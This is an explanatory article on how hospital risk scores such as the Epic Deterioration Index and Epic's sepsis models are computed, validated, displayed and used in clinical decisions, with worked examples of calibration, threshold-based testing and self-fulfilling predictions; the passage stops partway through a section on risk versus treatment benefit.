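# Displayed risk scores and clinical judgement in acute care

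## What is a displayed risk score, and how does it reach a clinician?

A displayed risk score is a number that hospital software computes from a patient's record and shows to the people treating that patient. It represents the chance that a particular event, called the predicted outcome, will happen within a set time. The event might be death, sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection), the need for a particular drug, or a move to intensive care. These scores are now common in acute care, which includes emergency departments, general wards and intensive care units. Patients there can get much worse within hours while the doctor or nurse on duty is looking after many others, so hospitals install the scores to catch deterioration that staff might otherwise miss. Whether seeing the score improves clinicians' judgement depends partly on what the number means.

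Bedside scores came before machine-learning models. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades how badly each organ system is failing. A clinician can work out either by hand. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) point out that when hospitals replace such scores with machine-learning models, doctors lose the ability to retrace every step of the calculation and notice when a patient falls outside its assumptions. No doctor, however expert, can do that at the bedside with a model of several hundred inputs.

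### From the bedside to the screen

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, has pneumonia and is on a general ward at Stanford Hospital in California. Early in the afternoon, a nurse measures her breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level and enters them in the electronic health record, which already contains her blood results from that morning. Epic Systems makes the record system. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) put Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41.3% in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Epic also supplies the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), the model that uses the patient's data. "Deterioration" here means worsening enough to need urgent help.

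Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe the EDI as an ordinal logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum converted into a level of risk. Every 15 minutes it takes in 31 clinical measures and produces a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the woman's score rises from 48 at noon to 66 at a quarter past two, passing Stanford's alarm threshold of 65. According to Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), a flag appears beside her name on the patient list, a notice opens in the record, and an alert goes to the mobile devices of her nurse and the resident doctors. The alert gives her risk of intensive care transfer or a rapid response call (an urgent summons to a specialist team) as more than 20% in the next 6 to 18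 hours, and includes an instruction to contact the charge nurse and the primary team. Anyone who opens the score can see how much each measure contributed to it.

Other models use more inputs. The one described in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) uses 97, including recent trends, the time of day and nurses' assessments. It combines them with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The hospital streams its data to cloud servers, which send the score back to the patient's record. When a measurement is missing, the software uses the last one recorded. A new score may therefore be based on old measurements, and a clinician may see a steady score for a patient whom nobody has examined for hours.

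### What the number is a chance of

A score of 66 means little until the reader knows what outcome it predicts, over what period, for which population and how often it is updated. These vary even for the EDI. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic trained the EDI to predict an escalation of care within 12 hours or death within 38 hours. Stanford wanted a warning that left time to act, so it tested the index on events 6 to 18 hours away. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested it on intensive care transfer or death on the ward within 24 hours. Most of these outcomes also depend partly on decisions. A transfer happens when a doctor requests it and a bed is free, so the same sick patient may count as a case in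 one hospital and not in another.

The population matters because a model's training data include some patients and not others. Epic, for example, excluded women in labour from the EDI's training data. The update interval determines how many chances each patient has to set off an alarm. In live use at 21 hospitals, the Churpek model scored the typical patient 74 times during one stay.

### Ranking patients, and getting the risk right

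Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of the EDI and got 0.79, which means the EDI ranks such a pair correctly about four times in five.

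Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with an ovarian cancer model that has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would give a woman almost certain to have cancer a risk below 1%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change. Conversely, on a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is right on average but cannot tell any two patients apart.

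A model's AUROC also depends on how the model is tested. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* ("framing" here means the set-up of the prediction problem, not the wording on a screen), Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) ran the same five algorithms on the same hospital records and changed only when the model made its prediction. The best AUROC was 0.91 when the model predicted at a fixed time before sepsis began, and 0.76 when it predicted at regular intervals, as it would on a ward. The first design is close to useless in practice, since clinicians don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. AUROC can differ between hospital units too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, one model reached 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

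To act on a score, a hospital usually picks a threshold and flags everyone at or above it. Four more measures then apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the score leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome; negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Suppose 1,000 patients, of whom 5% will deteriorate, and a score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

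| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Seven flags in ten are false, even though the score sounds accurate, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the patients who will stay well, and they outnumber the others 19 to 1. If only 1% of patients were going to deteriorate, the same score would have a positive predictive value of about 7%. The negative predictive value in the table is 98.8%, but 95% of these patients would have been fine anyway. The absence of a flag lowers the risk from 5% to a little over 1%.

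Real figures are often lower. At an EDI of 41 or more, Edelson and colleagues found a sensitivity of 51%, a specificity of 92% and a positive predictive value of 6.3%. Those figures treat each score as a separate prediction. The score is recalculated many times during a hospital stay, and over a whole stay the same threshold flagged 82% of the patients who deteriorated, but it flagged a third of all patients at least once. A reported sensitivity can therefore be very misleading if readers aren't told whether it is per score or per stay.

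Van Calster and colleagues consider the choice of threshold a medical question. A threshold of 10% implies that a clinician will accept up to nine false positives for each true positive, and only the harms and benefits of the treatment can justify that rate. Stanford instead began with the cut-off that gave the best statistical balance, at which sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. It then asked a group of clinicians whether they would want an alert that was right one time in five. Most said they would, knowing that it would miss four in five of the patients who deteriorated.

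### An index is not a percentage

Some scores are probabilities. An earlier version of eCART, which appears in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, gave the probability of deterioration within eight hours. Other scores are indexes, where a higher number means more risk but is not a probability. The two are easy to confuse when an index runs from 0 to 100.

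| Score at or above | Outcome and horizon | Share who had the outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI 41 | Intensive care transfer or ward death, 24 hours | 6.3% | Edelson and colleagues |
| EDI 54 | Intensive care transfer or ward death, 24 hours | 14.5% | Edelson and colleagues |
| EDI 65 | Rapid response call, cardiac arrest or intensive care transfer, 6 to 18 hours | 20% | Stanford Medicine |
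| EDI 68.3 | Mechanical ventilation, intensive care transfer or death, 12 hours | 10% | Byrd and colleagues |
| eCARTv5 97 | Intensive care transfer or ward death, 24 hours | 14.2% | Churpek and colleagues |

An EDI of 65 therefore means a risk far below 65%. Byrd and colleagues call the EDI's output a "probabilistic score", but when they tested it as a probability, its estimates were far too high. Their records did not capture the rapid response calls that the EDI also predicts, which may explain some of the gap, but no plausible number of missing calls would raise the observed 10% to the predicted 68%. The percentages in the table are also averages over everyone above the cut-off. If risk rises with the score, a patient who has only just reached 65 has a risk below 20%, so Stanford's "greater than 20%" overstates her risk.

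eCARTv5's developers rescaled the model's probabilities to run from 0 to 100 "for ease of interpretation". In one large study of live admissions, the average score was 53, although only about 3% of patients went from the ward to intensive care. A score in the fifties is therefore typical, and the number behaves more like a rank among ward patients than like a risk. A doctor who has not learned this could easily read such a score as a risk of about 50%. Even a score shown as a true probability can mislead, because its calibration can fail once a hospital starts using the model.

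### Display, alert, recommendation

The simplest way to deliver a score is passive display, which shows the number without requiring anyone to act on it. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, shows a colour-coded EDI on the nurses' summary report, on ward display boards and in an optional column of the patient list. Hospitals choose the score range for each colour. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey made scores up to 30 green, 31 to 59 yellow, and 60 or higher red. A score of 62 is therefore red at RWJBarnabas but does not trigger an alert at Stanford.

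An alert with a response notifies a named person or team when the score crosses a threshold, and they are expected to take a defined action. At Stanford, the bedside nurse and charge nurse assess the patient and then confer briefly with the doctors, in person or by telephone, within two hours. Gallo and colleagues linked this arrangement to fewer escalations of care, but stress that they evaluated the model, the alert and the conference as one package. RWJBarnabas sends its alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. At Duke, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the nurse who responds passes on any concern to the doctor on call and the bedside nurse, and puts the patient on a rounding list for the next 24 hours whether or not there is a concern. The pilot in *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index* had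 no pop-up alerts, but still made the charge nurse responsible for watching the list and acting on it.

A treatment recommendation goes further and specifies what to do for the patient. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises whether to support a patient's breathing with high-flow oxygen through the nose or with ventilation that doesn't need a breathing tube. This is a harder task than producing a risk score, because the model has to estimate what would happen to the patient under each treatment. In 1,261 intensive care stays, patients whose treatment matched the advice needed invasive ventilation less often and had a lower risk of death. This association does not show that following the advice helped, because doctors and the software may have agreed more often about the easier cases.

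### What clinicians ask to see

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. All worked with a simpler tool, which converts one set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more and ties each level to a mandatory response. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, and what they would like to see doesn't prove what would help them decide, but their complaints are specific enough to be useful.

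Doctors wanted to see how a patient's condition was changing and what was normal for that patient. "The trend is the biggest thing", said one registrar, because some patients always have a fast pulse and in others it is new and alarming. The tool used data from one moment at a time and did not account for the patient's usual state, current illnesses or drugs. One junior doctor described night-time calls about a patient whose systolic blood pressure was normally 95 and had fallen to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. Doctors also wanted to see which inputs had raised the score and by how much, and to change a threshold for a patient and see the score recalculated. Some hoped to learn why a patient was deteriorating, but a prediction model cannot ordinarily show this. For example, a high breathing rate may raise the score without being the cause of the deterioration.

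Doctors and nurses wanted different forms of output. Doctors found the points arbitrary and preferred the probability of a specific event. Nurses, who receive the alerts and have to pass them on, cared more about what they had to do at each score, and a senior nurse doubted that many clinicians think in probabilities. Stanford moved towards the nurses' preference. Its doctors kept saying that they learned nothing new from the model, yet they often had not acted on the risks they already knew about, so the hospital stopped showing predictions alone and added instructions.

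The Brisbane nurses had worked for some time with scores that came with instructions, and the experienced ones disliked the effect on their colleagues. They said some staff suspected that a patient was getting worse but did not call for help because the score had not reached the threshold. They also worried about when a diagnosis appeared on the screen. A nurse educator had seen people fixate on sepsis after a warning and overlook something more obvious. Blythe and colleagues recommend that, when the diagnosis is uncertain, software should not suggest one before a clinician has examined the patient.

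## Can the displayed number be taken at face value?

The Brisbane doctors wanted the probability of a specific event instead of points. A probability would help them only if it were roughly right. As with the ovarian cancer model, a high AUROC does not guarantee that.

The invented figures below cover 1,000 patients in five groups of 200. All three models rank the groups in the same order and therefore have the same AUROC.

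| Group | Share who had the outcome | Accurate model | Halved model | Exaggerated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Low | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 5% | 3.5% |
| High | 20% | 20% | 10% | 15.6% |
| Highest risk | 40% | 40% | 20% | 57% |
| Cases among all 1,000 | 154 | 154 | 77 | 154 |

The halved model predicts half as many cases as occur. The exaggerated model predicts the right total, so a hospital that checked only the total would find nothing wrong. But it predicts a twentieth of the real risk for the safest patients, and a 57% risk for the sickest group, fewer than half of whom have the outcome.

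Statisticians usually summarise such errors with two numbers. They convert each prediction p into log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fit a line to what happened:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log odds

The calibration slope is b. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model fits its training data too closely. The exaggerated model has a slope of about 0.5. The calibration intercept is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. An intercept of 0 means the predictions are right overall, a positive intercept means they are too low, and a negative one means they are too high. The halved model has an intercept of about 0.9.

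### Moving a model to another hospital

A sepsis model built for general practice shows the same problem in real data. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a test of it on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The AUROC was 0.84, but the model predicted only about 109 cases and there were 163, or 1.5 times as many. Sepsis was very common in this group, at 37%.

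A change in the outcome rate can make the displayed risks wrong without affecting how the model ranks patients. Suppose a model is developed at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, then used at one where 5% do, for reasons its inputs don't capture. The odds of sepsis fall from 1:9 to 1:19, or by slightly more than half. A patient with a displayed risk of 40% now has a true risk of about 24%. All patients' odds shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

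The outcome rate also depends on how a hospital defines the outcome. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under the research definition (Sepsis-3), 2.0% under a public health surveillance definition and 1.2% under one based on a Medicare quality measure, so no single displayed percentage could be right for all three.

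Researchers often leave calibration out of their reports. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* tabulates 13 studies and marks calibration as not reported for 11. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of outcomes in intensive care sepsis. An AUROC or its equivalent could be extracted from 64, but only 27 had tested their model on outside data. Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration for Epic's models because most of the validation studies did not report it.

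### The Epic Sepsis Model, old and new

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. At the alert threshold, the model flagged a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

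The model's performance also varied by hospital. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the nine hospitals in one study. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

These figures no longer apply to many hospitals. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version performed better than the old one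 at every site. The table gives the score threshold at which the new version detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 is more than twice the cut-off used at Michigan but below the one used at Emory. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

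Mass General Brigham trained the new version on about 250,000 of its own visits and then ran it silently, computing scores that clinicians never saw. Despite the local training, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and at every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The study's measure of calibration error, roughly the average gap between prediction and outcome, was 5 percentage points under the Sepsis-3 definition, which is larger than the average patient's risk of 2.9%.

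The high AUROCs above also describe whole hospital visits, but a doctor has to respond to a score at a particular moment. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston, without local training. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

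Taking the highest score makes the model look more accurate than it is because the analyst already knows who became septic. For those patients, Tuttle and colleagues used only the eight hours before onset, which excluded earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly figure also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, and local training might have raised it. In Wong and colleagues' study, where sites had retrained the model, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, but only 3% to 5% of the scores above the cut-off were correct.

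### When the score contains the clinician's own suspicion

A sepsis score is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already taken a step of this kind before the patient met the criteria.

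Antibiotics were among that model's inputs. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and can raise the score at the next update. The display doesn't show whether her order caused the rise, so she may take the higher score as independent support for her suspicion. Suppose she had put the chance of sepsis at 20%. If the rise were independent evidence strong enough to quadruple the odds, she should now put it at 50%, but if the rise came entirely from her own order, she should stay at 20%.

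Some of the fall to 0.47 occurred because there is less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was smaller than Epic's, which suggests that Epic's model did rely on clinicians' actions, but not that this reliance explains the whole loss.

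Ordinary checks for data leakage don't catch a model's reliance on clinicians' orders. Leakage usually means that a model uses information from the future, such as a discharge code in a prediction for the day of admission. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that an order already in the record is legitimate information, but that the same order may not exist yet for patients whom staff have overlooked. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the performance of published models that used the full record.

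The newer Epic model does better on predictions made before clinical recognition, which Wong and colleagues dated from the first order for antibiotics, lactate (a blood test for poor circulation) or a culture. The AUROC for those predictions was 0.80 to 0.90, only slightly lower than before sepsis onset. In the Mass General Brigham results for Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when the researchers kept only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. That paper's discussion nonetheless describes no significant loss before clinical recognition. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients remain in the analysis, so the size of the drop does not measure how much of the score came from clinicians' suspicion. Still, 0.75 is the more cautious figure for a hospital that wants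 the score to find patients before anyone has thought of testing them.

Clinicians' suspicion also affects which patients are counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the records showed both a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated was therefore counted as not having sepsis, and any alert for that patient counted as false. The official onset can also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics, on average, 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning three hours before the official onset might therefore reach a doctor who would already have begun treatment.

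A clinician's suspicion can still be a useful input. A nurse's worry, visible in how often she checks a patient, can be new information to a doctor on another floor, and the model in the CONCERN trial deliberately uses nurses' behaviour. But the score is misleading when the person whose suspicion raised it reads it as new evidence.

### When treatment makes a good prediction look wrong

When clinicians act on a score, they change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a bad outcome under usual care. The screen shows 40%, their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and 20 patients have the outcome instead of 40. The score was accurate for usual care, and acting on it prevented 20 bad outcomes, but an analyst who compared the predictions with the results would conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of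 two.

Rescaling the score to show 20% for these patients could then do harm, because doctors might stop treating them, and 40 in every 100 would again have the outcome. The 20% figure is correct only for patients who receive the treatment that the old figure prompted. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which the hospital can no longer observe directly.

### When a prediction brings about the outcome

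The opposite error, a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from outside acute care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

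In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group but doubles survival in the fast group. The new policy withholds it from the fast group, so 60 and 20 survive. Twenty more people die, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

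Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. Their proof covers a simple setting, with one treatment, two kinds of patient, and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, what a change in AUROC means depends on the old and new treatment policies:

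| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore arise without extreme conditions, but the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

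Good calibration does not guarantee that a displayed score helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed the outcome for the patients it describes, and they call such a model useless for decisions. That goes a little too far, because a score that lets doctors drop a burdensome, ineffective treatment leaves patients better off even if survival stays the same. But if a score is meant to help prevent the event it predicts, perfect calibration after deployment is a bad sign.

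Coma after cardiac arrest is the clearest clinical case of a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unconscious patients a 90% risk of death, and ten of them would live if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, every patient dies, and the prediction looks slightly too optimistic. An audit comparing deaths with predictions could not identify the ten who would have lived. If a later model were trained on those records, all 100 deaths would also count as evidence that such patients cannot survive.

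Bogdan, Salim and colleagues (2026) note in *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* that guidelines usually put off a definite prognosis until at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, so that early pessimism doesn't lead doctors to withdraw care too soon. Treatment choices can also easily influence a model's prognosis. In their own exploratory model, based on 108 patients at one centre, the highest level of breathing support each patient received in the first 72 hours dominated the predictions when it was included. That level partly reflects how ill a patient is and partly what the doctors decided to do, and they left it out of their main analysis.

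### What recalibration and monitoring can repair

A wrong scale is the easiest fault to fix. A hospital can run the model without showing its scores to clinicians, count how many patients at each score have the outcome, and then display that share instead of the raw score. This corrects the intercept, and the slope too if there are enough cases. It doesn't change the ranking of patients, so an AUROC of 0.63 stays the same. Retraining can improve the ranking, but according to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for this, which a small hospital may take years to collect. Mass General Brigham had seven times that number and still got a score that couldn't be read as a percentage, so retraining doesn't remove the need to recalibrate.

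A correction for the whole hospital can also leave the numbers wrong for particular groups. At the Boston hospitals, the same cut-off caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but 35% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its figure is rough, but the gap is wide enough that a hospital should check age groups separately.

Monitoring works best while the scores are hidden. Mass General Brigham tracked the AUROC each week of its silent trial and found no drift. A sudden fall then would point to a practical cause, such as a new laboratory system or a different mix of patients. Once clinicians can see the scores, a fall might mean the model has decayed or the treatment it prompts is working, and Wong and colleagues say there is no standard way to solve this problem. They argue that it affected their own results little, because the new model replaced an older one that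 was already sending alerts, and the rate of sepsis did not change. This is reasonable evidence that the switch did not distort the results much, but it can't show what would have happened to those patients without alerts.

To find out whether a displayed score is accurate and whether showing it helps patients, a hospital has to keep a comparison group whose clinicians do not see the score. It can check the score's calibration in that group, then see whether patients do better when their clinicians see the score. Even in the comparison group, the score is a risk under that hospital's ordinary care. A patient may have a 10% risk because nurses already check such patients every hour. If a doctor stopped the checks because the risk was only 10%, that figure would no longer be correct.

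## What should a moderate score lead a clinician to do, and what does it lead to?

If a hospital has checked that its risk score is accurate, a doctor can usually leave a patient alone at 1% and start treatment at 90%. A moderate score doesn't settle whether to treat, so the doctor may need more information, such as a blood test, a scan or another hour of observation. Gathering it is sometimes the wrong choice, depending on how much harm the test does and whether the result could change the treatment.

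### The threshold model

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the standard way to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. They considered a doctor who must either treat or not treat, with no further test available. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If doing nothing counts as zero, treating is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. This is positive when p is greater than H/(H + B), so the doctor should treat only above that probability.

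In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. The test itself does harm T, which can include pain, radiation, expense and the time a sick patient spends waiting for the result. If the doctor tests everyone and treats only those with a positive result, the average value per patient is:

p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

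The first term is the benefit to sick patients whom the test finds. The second is the harm to well patients who get a false positive and are treated for nothing, and the third is the harm of testing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the two thresholds by comparing this value with each alternative. Testing is exactly as good as doing nothing when the expression equals zero. Solving for p gives:

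testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + T) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

Testing is exactly as good as treating at once when the expression equals pB − (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

(1 − p) × Sp × H − T = p × (1 − Se) × B

On the left is the harm that the test spares well patients, less its own harm. On the right is the benefit lost by sick patients whom the test misses. Solving for p again gives:

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

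The doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Below that range she should neither test nor treat, and above it she should treat without testing.

In this example, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is ten times the harm of treating one who doesn't, so B = 10 and H = 1. The test has a harm of 0.1, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The testing threshold is (0.2 + 0.1)/(0.2 + 9), or about 3%. The test-treatment threshold is (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 39%. The table gives the total value of each choice for 1,000 patients.

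| Probability of disease | Do nothing | Test, treat if positive | Treat at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −116 | −780 | Do nothing |
| 6% | 0 | 252 | −340 | Test |
| 20% | 0 | 1,540 | 1,200 | Test |
| 50% | 0 | 4,300 | 4,500 | Treat at once |

In this example, the doctor should treat a patient with a 50% risk without testing, even though she is as unsure as she can be about whether the patient is sick. The test would miss a tenth of the sick patients, who need the treatment badly, and the healthy ones lose little by being treated. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most at the probability where treating and not treating are equally good, which here is 1/11, or about 9%. The "moderate" risk at which a test is most useful can therefore be one that most people would call low.

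The range also depends on the test. If its harm rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the range shrinks to between 8% and 17%, and if the harm exceeds about 0.64, the test is never worth doing. The same patient may therefore be above the threshold for one test and below it for another. A nurse can examine someone at almost any level of risk, because this takes a few minutes and does no harm, but a CT scan with injected dye is justified over a narrower range.

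### When the display is too high

Suppose the screen shows 6% for a patient whose real risk is 2%. The doctor orders the test, which would be right if the risk were 6%. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 20 are sick, and the test finds 18 of them, for a benefit of 180 units. It also wrongly flags 196 well patients, whose treatment does 196 units of harm, and the testing itself does another 100. The total harm is 296 units, so as a group the patients would have been better off without the test.

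Even a harmless test would be useless here, because no result should change what the doctor does. A patient with a positive result would have an 8.4% chance of being sick, still below the 9.1% at which treatment starts to do more good than harm.

An error in the score affects this decision only if it moves the number across a threshold. If the score shows 20% for a patient whose true risk is 10%, the doctor still orders the same test. But the halved model in the previous section would show 2.5% for a patient at 5%, and the doctor would skip a test that was worth doing. For a hospital that wants the score to guide testing, calibration near the thresholds matters more than average calibration.

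Testing thresholds in emergency medicine can be very low. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, the trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a threshold of 1.8%, calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's method. The test is D-dimer, a simple blood test, and its harm comes mostly from the CT scan that doctors must order after a positive result. When the probability of an embolism is below 1.8%, the scan does more harm than good.

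Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, used the same method for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related emergency) and got 2%. They then tried two ways of estimating the risk on 7,059 emergency patients. One was a published regression equation. The other was a computer program that looked up earlier patients with the same eight characteristics, such as age group, sweating and certain changes on the heart tracing, and reported how many had the syndrome.

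| | Regression equation | Matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Median displayed risk | 24% | 5.5% |
| Patients below the 2% threshold | 3.5% | 24% |
| Share of those patients who had the syndrome | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Only 8.5% of all the patients had the syndrome within 30 days, so the equation's numbers were far too high. Doctors who followed the equation strictly would have sent about 1,400 more of these patients for further tests than doctors who followed the matching program. Kline and colleagues treated an equation score between 10% and 30% as moderate risk, and 7% of the patients in that range had the syndrome. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because the equation predicts acute cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), whereas the study counted heart attacks, procedures to open or bypass arteries, and deaths. A doctor reading the number on a screen could not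 have allowed for this difference.

### A high risk is not a large benefit

The p in these formulas is the probability that the patient has a disease now. Many displayed scores instead predict a future event. Putting such a score into these formulas is a mistake, because the risk of an event doesn't show how much a treatment would reduce that risk.

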